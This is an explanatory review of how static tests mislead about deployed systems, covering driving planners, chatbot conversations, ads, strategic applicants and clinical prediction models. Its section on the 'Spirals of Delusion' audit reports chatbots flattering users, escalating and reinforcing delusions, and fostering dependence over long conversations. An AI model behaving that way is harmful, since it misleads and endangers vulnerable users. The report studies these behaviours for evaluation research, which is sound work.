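Researchers on automated driving have measured how far static and dynamic tests disagree. Many of them use nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, to test planners, the software that chooses a car's path. nuPlan offers three tests, all scored from 0 to 100:

- In the static test, the simulator replays the recording for every vehicle, including the planner's own. The score depends on how closely the planner's proposed path for the next eight seconds matches the human driver's.
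- In the non-reactive simulation, the planner controls its car for 15 seconds, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if its car is in the way.
- In the reactive simulation, the other vehicles respond. They follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that keeps a car at a target speed and a safe distance from the one in front.

Both simulations are dynamic, because the car's position depends on what the planner did before. Their scores reward progress and penalise collisions, leaving the road, speeding and uncomfortable driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran all three tests on the planners of the time and on several of their own, whose names begin with PDM:

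| Planner | Static | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 44 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver's path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives the centre line of the route and the car's last two seconds of motion, but no information about other vehicles. It had the best static score of any planner. Dauner and colleagues show one simulated scenario in which PDM-Open extrapolates from its own small errors until the car leaves the road. PDM-Closed is a set of rules that generates 15 possible paths, simulates each and chooses the best.

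The disagreement has another cause besides compounding error. In the same scenario, IDM's static score fell because it took a different lane from the human driver, even though it stayed safely on the road. Any test that treats one person's choice as the only right answer has this fault, with or without feedback.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's static score can rise without any change in its driving. It takes the path from PDM-Closed and adds learned corrections to everything beyond the first two seconds. The simulator uses only the first two seconds to steer, so the corrections never affect the car. They raised the static score from 44 to 84 and left both simulation scores unchanged. The simulation scores also have a bias. Some of PDM-Closed's 92 reflects a good fit to the test, because it selects its path using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own scoring rules.

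The recorded human path scored 94 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 80 when they reacted according to IDM. The human had responded to the actual traffic, so the recording couldn't adjust when IDM put the other cars in different places. A real driver presumably would have adjusted, so the 14-point drop doesn't measure human skill. It shows that a result can depend heavily on how the simulated traffic behaves, and IDM is only a rough model of other drivers.

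Testing one part of a system separately can mislead in the same way. Developers of software that forecasts where other road users will go compete on static accuracy, and only 8 cm separated the top 20 entries on one leaderboard. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected such forecasts to planners in nuPlan. Higher accuracy did not always lead to better driving, and some models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. One reason is that a planner uses a new forecast at every step, so consistency between successive forecasts matters, while the competitions score only one forecast per road user in each scenario.

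### When a static score can stand in for a dynamic test

Static tests are easy to run and repeat, so developers would like one that predicts the result of a dynamic test. NAVSIM, a later driving benchmark, scores a planner's path by whether the car would hit something, leave the road or fail to make progress over four seconds, rather than by how far the path is from the human driver's. A sensible path in a different lane can therefore score well.

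Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results to compare both kinds of static score with Bench2Drive, a dynamic test on 220 short routes where simulated traffic reacts. They measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Across seven methods, the reported correlation between distance from the human's path and driving quality was ρ = −0.36 (*p* = 0.43). A smaller distance should go with better driving, so a useful measure would have a ρ close to −1. The seven published pairs of figures give about −0.14 instead, which is even weaker. Across eight methods, NAVSIM's safety-aware score had a ρ of 0.90 (*p* = 0.002).

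With only eight methods, an approximate 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.55 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anything from moderate to nearly perfect. The methods also differ in their cameras, size and training data, and the same system can score about 5 points higher or lower on Bench2Drive from one run to the next.

The two rankings put 25 of the 28 possible pairs of methods in the same order. Two of the three exceptions involve SafeDrive, which has the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third on the static test but fifth on the dynamic one. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses only about 2% on a four-second test, but over several minutes it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. They consider this mechanism plausible but haven't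 tested it directly.

Whether the static score is good enough depends on the developer's decision. A developer who used it to cut the eight methods down to three would have kept the two methods that drove best, but one who used it to pick a single method would have chosen DriveSuprim, which scored 83 on the dynamic test, over SparseDriveV2, which scored 89.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add some of the missing feedback to a static test. The planner first proposes a path from a real camera image, and the software works out where the car would be four seconds later. The planner then starts again from a set of synthetic images, which show the road from various positions near the point the human driver reached. Each result counts for more the closer its starting position is to where the planner's own path ended, with weight

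*w* = exp(−*d*²/2σ²),

where *d* is the distance between the two points and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The final score is the score from the real image multiplied by the weighted average from the synthetic ones. Every image exists before the test begins, so the inputs are static, and only the weights depend on what the planner did.

Across 83 planners, pseudo-simulation accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores on a full dynamic simulation, compared with 70% for the best earlier static method. It needed 13 runs of the planner per scenario instead of 80. But most of the 83 planners are variants of a few designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 83 unrelated planners would. Cao and colleagues compared the score only with another simulator, so they don't claim that it predicts driving on real roads.

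The check on the synthetic images also directly measures the problem that Ross and Bagnell described. One planner, trained only on real images, scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on synthetic images of the same scenes, and 44.2 on synthetic images from the shifted positions. Switching to synthetic images lowered its score by about one point, and starting away from the human's path seems to explain most of the further 17-point drop.

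A static test can replace a dynamic one for some decisions if someone has compared the two on similar systems. The comparison may not carry over to new designs. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which static error predicted failures in simulation within one family of models but not between families. Developers can also weaken the link between static scores and driving performance by optimising for the static score, as happened with PDM-Hybrid, which gained 40 points without driving any better.

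### Long conversations

A chatbot produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it endorses a false claim in its third reply, that endorsement is part of the input for the fourth, and the user may also build on it. The *T*²ε bound doesn't directly apply to conversations, because they have no single expert path to copy and the user can correct a mistake at any point. But a user who trusts the chatbot may reinforce its mistakes instead.

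According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the few safety tests that run over several turns often assume a user who is trying to cause harm. They leave out people who are harmed while using a chatbot in good faith, such as someone who relies on a sympathetic chatbot and puts off seeing a doctor. Every reply in such a conversation could pass a test if judged alone.

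Interactive evaluations can measure how a chatbot's behaviour changes over a conversation. Some chatbots begin to express human-like desires only after a few turns. Interactive evaluations can also measure effects on the user's beliefs, decisions, mood and reliance on the system, some of which last beyond the conversation. Measuring those effects requires data about people, since a rater who labels a reply manipulative hasn't shown that it influenced anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore count a study as static if people only judge single replies, however many people take part. They suggest using experiments with people to find which patterns of behaviour cause harm, then checking for those patterns with cheaper static tests. Driving researchers similarly validate a static score by comparing it with a dynamic one.

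### The "Spirals of Delusion" audit

In 2025, journalists reported cases in which long conversations with chatbots appeared to feed users' delusions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how two OpenAI models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, behave in such conversations. They used 14 opening messages, most of them about conspiracy theories or written as if by someone in the early stages of mania. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. It was instructed to be trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to start it.

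They ran each opening message on both models in two ways. For the chat interface, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. For the API, the interface through which other software calls a model, a program passed the messages along. This gave 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four protective ones (disagreement, calming the user, changing the subject and suggesting outside help), rating each instance from 1 to 3. The average totals per turn were:

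| Model and interface | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-4o, chat | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat | 2.26 | 3.22 |

OpenAI provides these API versions so that developers can use the same models as the ChatGPT website, but ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. Its score for suggesting outside help was 40 times higher on the website. The website may add instructions and filters, or pass sensitive conversations to a different model. ChatGPT-5 looked slightly better through the API than on the website, but with 14 conversations in each condition, the gap in harmful behaviour is well within the margin of error. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results, even though most automated tests use the API because it is cheaper and easier.

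On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated at similar rates for the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. A test of only the opening replies would have found little difference between them. Their overall scores for suggesting outside help were almost the same, 0.81 and 0.85, but ChatGPT-4o made most of its suggestions early, peaking at turn 4, while ChatGPT-5 made more as the conversation went on. A user who becomes more deluded over time probably needs the suggestions later.

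The audit doesn't establish how much of the divergence comes from errors that carry forward. The two models received different messages after the opening, because Kimi K2 was replying to different answers. To separate the causes, researchers could give both models the same first ten turns and compare their next responses.

The simulated user also limits the findings, because Kirgis and colleagues did not calibrate it against real conversations. In one case it claimed to be riding in an ambulance and then arriving at hospital, all while it kept chatting. They used temporary chats, which excluded the website's memory of earlier conversations, and real users may continue for far more than 20 turns. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, but the main results held whichever assistant's grades they used, and when GPT-5 did the grading.

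Even a perfect dynamic test predicts later behaviour only if the system stays the same, and one comparison in the audit suggests that it may not. The audit took its opening messages from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark that had tested the same API versions in mid-August 2025, shortly after ChatGPT-5 came out. At that time ChatGPT-5 scored roughly ten times higher for harmful behaviour than for protective behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it in early October, it scored much higher for protective behaviour. Differences between the two studies might explain some of this reversal, but ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is more likely. The name they tested, "gpt-5-chat-latest", refers to whichever version ChatGPT is using at the time, so OpenAI could replace the model without changing the name.

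## People who change their behaviour in response

People may treat an AI system differently after a few months even if the company has left it unchanged. Users learn which outputs are worth their attention, and applicants learn what the system rewards. Sometimes people who never use the system have to change their rules because of it. These responses build up over days, months or years, so a short test before release can easily miss them.

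### Users who learn to ignore advertisements

Internet companies try out changes with A/B tests, which give a random group of users the new version (B) while another group keeps the old one (A). *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) distinguishes the short-term effect of a change, which an A/B test measures directly, from its long-term effect once everyone has the new version and has adjusted to it.

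Suppose a page of search results carries two advertisements and users click on each of them 5% of the time, which makes 100 clicks per thousand pages. An engineer doubles the number of advertisements to four. The click rate immediately drops to 3% because the extra advertisements are less relevant, but total clicks rise to 120 per thousand pages. Over the following months, users who repeatedly see poor advertisements stop looking at them. If this eventually cuts their clicking by 20%, and half of the remaining change happens each month, the total falls to 108 clicks after one month, 102 after two and 99 after three, and settles at 96. An engineer who measured clicks after one month would see an 8% gain, even though the change eventually causes a 4% loss.

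Google's engineers call this learned change ads blindness. They use ads sightedness for the opposite, when good advertisements make users more willing to click. Running an A/B test for longer doesn't isolate either one. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the immediate effect of the change being tested also varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. These variations can be larger than the learned change, and the engineers found it practically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

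They solved the problem by showing both groups the same page for a while at the end of the A/B test. If the group that used to see four advertisements still clicks less often, the difference must come from what its members saw before. A similar comparison before the test checks that the two groups started out alike.

This gives no result until the test ends, often after several months, so the engineers added another group. Google tracks users by cookies, small files that identify a browser. Each day the engineers draw a new random set of cookies from a large pool that normally gets the old page, and show those users the new page for that day only. These newcomers and the long-term group see the same page that day but differ in what they saw before. In the example, after one month the newcomers would click on 3.0% of advertisements and the long-term group on 2.7%.

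Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. After each one, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, and one learning rate fitted all ten. Engineers can therefore predict the final change from an early measurement. If they know that half the change happens in the first month, a fall of 10% by then implies an eventual fall of 20%. Hohnhold and colleagues also built models that predict the long-term effect from the quality of the advertisements, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict.

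These studies led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They conclude that "more ads equals more money" is wrong in the long run, though a short A/B test might support it. This is a company's account of its own experiments, and it rests on a few studies of about three months each. People who delete their cookies also drop out of the long-term group. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because ad quality predicts the size of the effect and there is no obvious reason why it should predict who deletes cookies.

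Other measures can mislead in the same way. According to *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a search engine that returns worse results gets more queries at first, because people have to search again, but loses users later.

A short test of such a change can still be adequate if the immediate gain is much larger than any loss likely to come as users learn from the new version. If a change raised clicks by 60% and users then cut their clicking by a fifth, clicks would still be up 28%. A short test can also be adequate if the test users have already had months of experience with the new version, or if people will use the product too rarely to learn much from it. These conditions don't account for advertisers, who may also respond to having fewer places to buy. An experiment that assigns individual users at random can't detect that response, which is one reason economists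 sometimes randomise whole groups.

### Bias that users pick up from a system

People can also carry what they learn from a system into their own judgements. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and its output was "more sad" 65% of the time.

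The network exaggerated the bias because the labels it was trained on were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a network trained to match them does best by always answering "sad", which is right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on labels like these, it always answered "sad". When they instead switched 3% of accurate labels to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%.

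Another 50 people then did the task alongside the biased network. For each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. That share rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks of trials to 61.4% in the last.

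The researchers repeated this with answers from people in place of the network's, and also misled some participants about where the answers came from. Each condition had 50 participants:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (indistinguishable from zero) |

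Both the AI's more extreme answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed.

A different task gave smaller effects. When 120 people estimated the share of dots moving to the right, an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average error in that direction from 0.6 to 2.7 points (0.28 standard deviations). An accurate algorithm improved their judgement by a similar amount, but participants thought it had influenced them more than the biased one had.

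Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. They then asked 100 people to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces, both before and after seeing the generated pictures. The share who chose the white man rose from 32% to 38%. It didn't rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

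The original participants leaned 3 points towards "sad" and the people who worked with the network leaned 6 points, so one pass through the loop roughly doubled the bias. That would be a loop gain of about 2, enough for the bias to keep growing until it reached some limit. But the researchers never trained a second network on the newly biased participants, so they didn't observe whether the bias would keep growing. They also didn't test whether it lasts once people stop using the system.

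The researchers repeated the dots and Stable Diffusion experiments and got similar results. Later work by others covers related effects. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues which found that flattering chatbots can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more dependent on the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's beliefs over long conversations. Neither paper replicates the face experiment.

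If people who check a system's output gradually come to share its errors, a test with new checkers will overstate how many errors experienced checkers catch. Their bias could also reach the next version of the system if developers train it on users' ratings.

One test may be enough if the system is accurate on the relevant judgements, because users' own judgements then become more accurate as they learn from it. Otherwise the test has to last until users' bias levels off, or include people who have already used a similar system for a long time. In the face experiment, the bias grew by about 2 points per block, and the results didn't show where it would stop. The bias barely appeared in the first block, so light use may do little harm, although people saw each set of Stable Diffusion pictures for only a second and a half.

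### Applicants who adapt to the rule that judges them

People have a stronger reason to adapt when a system decides whether they get something they want. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, reviews the theory of this, known as strategic classification. It treats the decision as a game in which the organisation moves first. It announces its rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change the features that the rule uses. An applicant with features *x* who presents features *x*′ instead receives

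benefit of the decision at *x*′ − cost of changing *x* to *x*′,

and chooses the *x*′ that makes this as large as possible.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a credit score of at least 60. In its past records, everyone at or above 60 repaid and everyone below defaulted, so the rule makes no errors when tested on those records. A loan is worth £1,000 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs £100, for example in fees for opening new accounts. An applicant with score *x* will pay to reach 60 if 100 × (60 − *x*) is at most 1,000, so if *x* is at least 50.

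| Original score | Cost of reaching 60 | Gain after cost | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | £1,500 | −£500 | Stays at 45; the lender refuses |
| 52 | £800 | £200 | Moves to 60; the lender approves |
| 58 | £200 | £800 | Moves to 60; the lender approves |
| 63 | £0 | £1,000 | Stays at 63; the lender approves |

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lender expects to approve 40% of applicants and have no defaults. Instead it approves 50%, and a fifth of its borrowers default, because new accounts don't make anyone more likely to repay.

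People cross the line if they are within 1,000/100 = 10 points of it. In general, the width of this band is the benefit divided by the cost per point, and an evaluator can estimate both before release. If a point cost £500, the band would be 2 points wide and the lender would get 2% of its decisions wrong instead of 10%.

A lender that foresees this response can set the line at 70. Applicants who originally scored below 60 then find it too expensive to reach 70, so the lender again approves exactly the people who will repay. But those between 60 and 70 spend an average of £500 each to get a loan they already deserved. If a point costs some applicants £200, perhaps because they have to borrow the fees, they can afford only 5 points. Those of them who originally scored between 60 and 65 then lose loans they would have repaid.

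A lender that retrains step by step may never reach 70. Suppose it treats wrong approvals and wrong refusals as equally bad, and raises the line slightly whenever most of the borrowers bunched there default. When the line reaches 65, the people bunched there have original scores between 55 and 65. Half of them repay, so the lender stops raising the line, with 5% of its decisions still wrong. In the terms of performative prediction, its rule is stable but not optimal.

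The example assumes that applicants know the rule and work out their best response. Podimata notes that most of the research assumes this too, although people rarely have full information about the rules used to judge them. Applicants who misjudge the line may spend money without reaching it, or not try at all.

### Gaming and real improvement

Some changes that people make to satisfy a rule also make them better candidates. Podimata contrasts students who switch schools to raise their class ranking with students who study more. The research distinguishes improvement, which means changing a causal feature that affects the outcome, from gaming, which means changing a proxy feature that was only correlated with the outcome in past data.

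Suppose the applicants in the example raised their scores by paying off debts, and this made them as reliable as anyone else with a score of 60. The lender would still approve 50% of applicants, but nobody would default, and the test's error rate of zero would still be correct. The scores move equally far in both versions, so the evaluator can't tell from the size of the change alone whether the test result will stay correct. The evaluator also has to know whether the new behaviour affects repayment. Past records alone aren't enough to establish this, because a causal feature and a proxy can predict repayment equally well until people start to change them.

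The credit-scoring simulation in *Performative Prediction* assumes that all adaptation is gaming. It takes real records of borrowers and adds an invented response. Applicants can change some features, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age, and no change affects whether they default. They benefit from any reduction in their predicted risk, so everyone has a reason to adapt, including people far from any cut-off. Moving a feature from *x* to *x*′ costs (*x*′ − *x*)²/2ε. An applicant keeps going until the next small step costs as much as it gains, which happens at

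*x*′ = *x* − εθ,

where θ is the weight that the model gives to the feature. A larger ε makes changes cheaper, and it also sets the sensitivity of the data to the model. When ε was small, retraining settled within a few rounds. When it was large, each round moved the model further and retraining never settled.

The simulation assumes how applicants respond, so a real lender can't use it to find out which side of the threshold it is on. It does show that a test of a model's ranking can stay valid after release when a test of its predicted probabilities does not. All applicants in the simulation make the same change, so an unchanged model still ranks them in the same order, but its predicted risks are now too low. Applicants with different costs would make different changes, which could alter the ranking too.

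A single test of a rule like this is easiest to defend when few people are close enough to the cut-off to gain by crossing it. One test can also be enough if the test records come from applicants who already faced a similar rule, because the records then include their attempts to game it. This holds only while the new model uses much the same features and cut-off. Small-scale use also helps, since few people will study the rule of a lender that makes a hundred loans a year unless someone publishes a guide to it.

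### When an action becomes almost free

A system can also disrupt arrangements among people it was never meant to judge. In his talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of restaurants around Granary Square in London, where it is hard to get a table. Someone could ask an AI assistant to book many restaurants, keep the booking they like best and cancel the others. Restaurants can tolerate this from one person, but if everybody does it, restaurants have to stop taking telephone bookings or charge for cancellations.

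People could always have made spare bookings, but it took too much effort. Suppose a spare booking is worth £1 to a diner, who would pay £3 to avoid ten minutes on the telephone. Hardly anyone makes one. An assistant that does it for a penny makes it worthwhile for everyone. If each party books five restaurants and keeps one booking, a restaurant with all 40 tables booked can expect eight parties. It could accept 200 bookings to compensate, but if the parties choose independently, more than 40 would arrive on nearly half of all evenings. A £2 cancellation fee would make spare bookings unattractive again, but diners whose plans change for ordinary reasons would also have to pay it.

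Game theorists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium if nobody gains by departing from it alone. One booking per party was an equilibrium only because telephone calls took effort. Leibo calls the danger "equilibrium selection risk", and suggests that misinformation may be another case, since anyone can now produce it in endless quantities. Such changes reinforce themselves, because each party that books five restaurants makes it harder for others to get a table with a single booking, which gives them a reason to book several too. Leibo expects these changes to take months or a few years, and notes that they can also lead to a better equilibrium.

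A test before release would probably give the booking assistant a high score, because one person with five bookings nearly always gets a table and no restaurant changes its policy over one person. A small pilot would have the same result. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a more elaborate failure, in which three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings, the restaurants' own systems overbook in response, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Every system does what its designers asked, but fully booked restaurants are half empty while hundreds of people can't get a table.

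Trivedi and colleagues accept that competition can correct such behaviour when people deal with each other repeatedly, know who the others are and can punish bad conduct. But they argue that AI systems often act anonymously or through intermediaries, which weakens all three conditions. Restaurants can partly get around this by asking for a card number and charging cancellation fees. Even if the fees worked well, though, the assistant's test score would be out of date, because it came from a time when cancelling was free.

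### Tests in which the other parties adapt

Trivedi and colleagues want evaluators to include these responses in the test, so their definition of a dynamic evaluation requires other parties that adapt to the system. The score then measures the system and those parties together. For the booking assistant, the test would need simulated diners, restaurants that can change their booking rules, and perhaps rival assistants. The evaluators would let them all adapt and then count how many users got a table.

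The result depends on which equilibrium the simulation reaches. If the restaurants introduce a fee, the assistant makes one booking per user and may still do well. If they stop taking bookings, the assistant is useless. Both outcomes are plausible, so the evaluators have to say which equilibrium they are measuring and why they expect it.

Evaluators also have to decide how far each party anticipates the others. A restaurant that expects four out of five bookings to be cancelled will overbook. An assistant that predicts overbooking may tell its users to arrive early, and a restaurant that expects early arrivals may start asking for deposits. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, so evaluators must choose where to stop it, and their choice can change the score.

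Scores are hard to compare too. In a static test every system answers the same questions, but restaurants that have adapted to one assistant behave differently from those that have adapted to another, so the difference between scores of 80% and 70% may be due more to the restaurants than to the assistants. Evaluators could start every test with the same simulated restaurants, give them the same method of learning, and repeat the test with several populations to see how much the scores vary. Trivedi and colleagues treat comparability across runs, systems and populations as a requirement, and say that no existing method meets all their requirements. Many tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, include other parties but script what they do.

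The simulated parties also have to resemble real ones. Trivedi and colleagues call for calibrating them against deployment, but a new kind of system hasn't been deployed yet, so its first test has to use assumptions from older systems. Leibo expects simulations built from AI agents to improve as the agents do.

Evaluators can skip such a test for some systems. If restaurants already take deposits, easier booking would do little harm, and in a city where most diners already use such assistants, evaluators could see how restaurants had responded. Trivedi and colleagues also accept that people may adapt only slightly to weaker systems. Otherwise the safest course is to limit the number of users. A trial with 200 people could justify offering the assistant to a few hundred Londoners, but it would be poor evidence for a release to two million.

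## Decisions that alter the outcomes they are judged by

A loan applicant may change her behaviour to get a better decision. An unconscious patient in intensive care can't respond to a prediction, but his doctors can, and their response can change what happens to him. A prediction can also change what gets recorded. Police who patrol a district because a model predicts crime there will find offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. When a prediction changes outcomes or records, accuracy measured after release doesn't mean the same thing as accuracy measured in the test.

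### A useful model that looks wrong

Suppose a hospital's model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death. Staff see the warning and treat these patients more intensively, and 20 of them die instead of 40. An evaluator who compares the predictions with the records concludes that the model is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated risks don't match how often patients die. But the mismatch arose only because staff acted on the predictions and prevented some of the deaths.

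The model also seems to have become worse at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive. Suppose another 100 patients have a 10% risk, which the model also predicts correctly, and staff treat them as before. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Without the extra treatment, the high-risk group would have contained 40 of the 50 deaths and 60 of the 150 survivors, for an AUC of 0.70. With it, the group contains 20 of the 30 deaths and 80 of the 170 survivors, and the AUC is 0.60.

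Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns that a patient with sepsis is about to develop dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never falls. They point out that the models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatments may end up with the lowest measured accuracy.

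Retraining can make this worse. A new version trained on the latest records would estimate these patients' risk at 20%. If the hospital gives the extra treatment only above 30%, staff will stop giving it to them, and deaths will return to 40 in 100. The next version will estimate the risk at 40%, and the hospital could go on alternating between giving the treatment and withholding it.

Health officials in Scotland have had to consider this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. When researchers developed its fourth version, family doctors could already see scores from the third and might have acted on them. A patient who stayed out of hospital because of a warning would look low-risk in the new training data. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* treats this potential effect as important when one version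 replaces another.

### A harmful model that looks right

A prediction can also lead doctors to withhold treatment, and the outcome may then confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for patients with a good chance of surviving six months, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the patients who benefit least.

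Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the hospital gave everyone radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survived six months, and the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours get no radiotherapy, and only 20 of them survive six months. The AUC rises to 0.71, although 20 more patients die within six months.

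Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC means harm. They assume that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so a higher AUC means that the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. Whether that is good depends on which group changed:

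| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The first row of the table covers the radiotherapy case, and the last covers the hospital that saved 20 lives. In numerical experiments, models could be harmful and still have a rising AUC without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Real policies are usually more complicated than "treat everyone", and van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing a model that a hospital introduced without proper evaluation, not for new ones.

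Calibration doesn't solve the problem. In the same setting, they prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if nobody's treatment changed or the changes didn't affect outcomes. A hospital that requires good calibration at both times will therefore accept only models that have no effect on its patients' outcomes.

Retraining can also entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. Such patients don't get ECMO, so they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital can't learn whether it would now save these patients, because none of them receive it.

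Even counting deaths may not reveal a self-fulfilling prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. For example, a prophecy is operative if a patient dies because doctors, expecting his death, switch off his ventilator, but he would have died on it anyway. In the records, he looks the same as a patient who would have recovered if the ventilator had been left on.

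### Simulated hospitals

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) estimated how much these effects could damage a model. They simulated the models' effects on patients using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. In the first two scenarios, staff prevented a fixed share of the bad outcomes that a model correctly predicted, and the researchers changed the records to match. They set each model to catch 90% of the bad outcomes and measured its specificity, the share of other patients for whom it raises no alarm.

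| Scenario | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| The hospital retrains a mortality model once after using it | Specificity falls by 9% to 39% |
| The hospital builds a mortality model after using a model for kidney injury | Specificity falls by 8% to 15% |
| The hospital uses both models at once | The share of predictions that are both correct and still valid falls by 1% to 28% |

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), the preprint of the study, describes a retraining run on the Boston data in which staff prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths. A single retraining still cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per hundred survivors. Losses levelled off after two or three rounds. The run also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classed as low-risk died because staff neglected them, so successful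 treatment may not explain the whole loss. But Vaid and colleagues report that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect.

In the second scenario, preventing a kidney injury also prevented the death that would have followed it. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data for the mortality model, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. When staff prevented half of the correctly predicted injuries, they also prevented 185 of those deaths. The new mortality model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63, while its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. A hospital that checked only the AUC might notice little change in performance.

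The third scenario affects even a model that its developers never retrain. When staff act on one prediction, they change the patient's condition, so another model's earlier prediction may no longer apply. The simulation treats every such prediction as invalid. It produced 259 invalid predictions when staff acted on 10% of correct warnings and 12,803 when they acted on 75%. These counts probably overstate the damage, because many of those predictions would still have been right. Even so, testing a model in a hospital that uses no others provides little evidence of how it will work alongside five.

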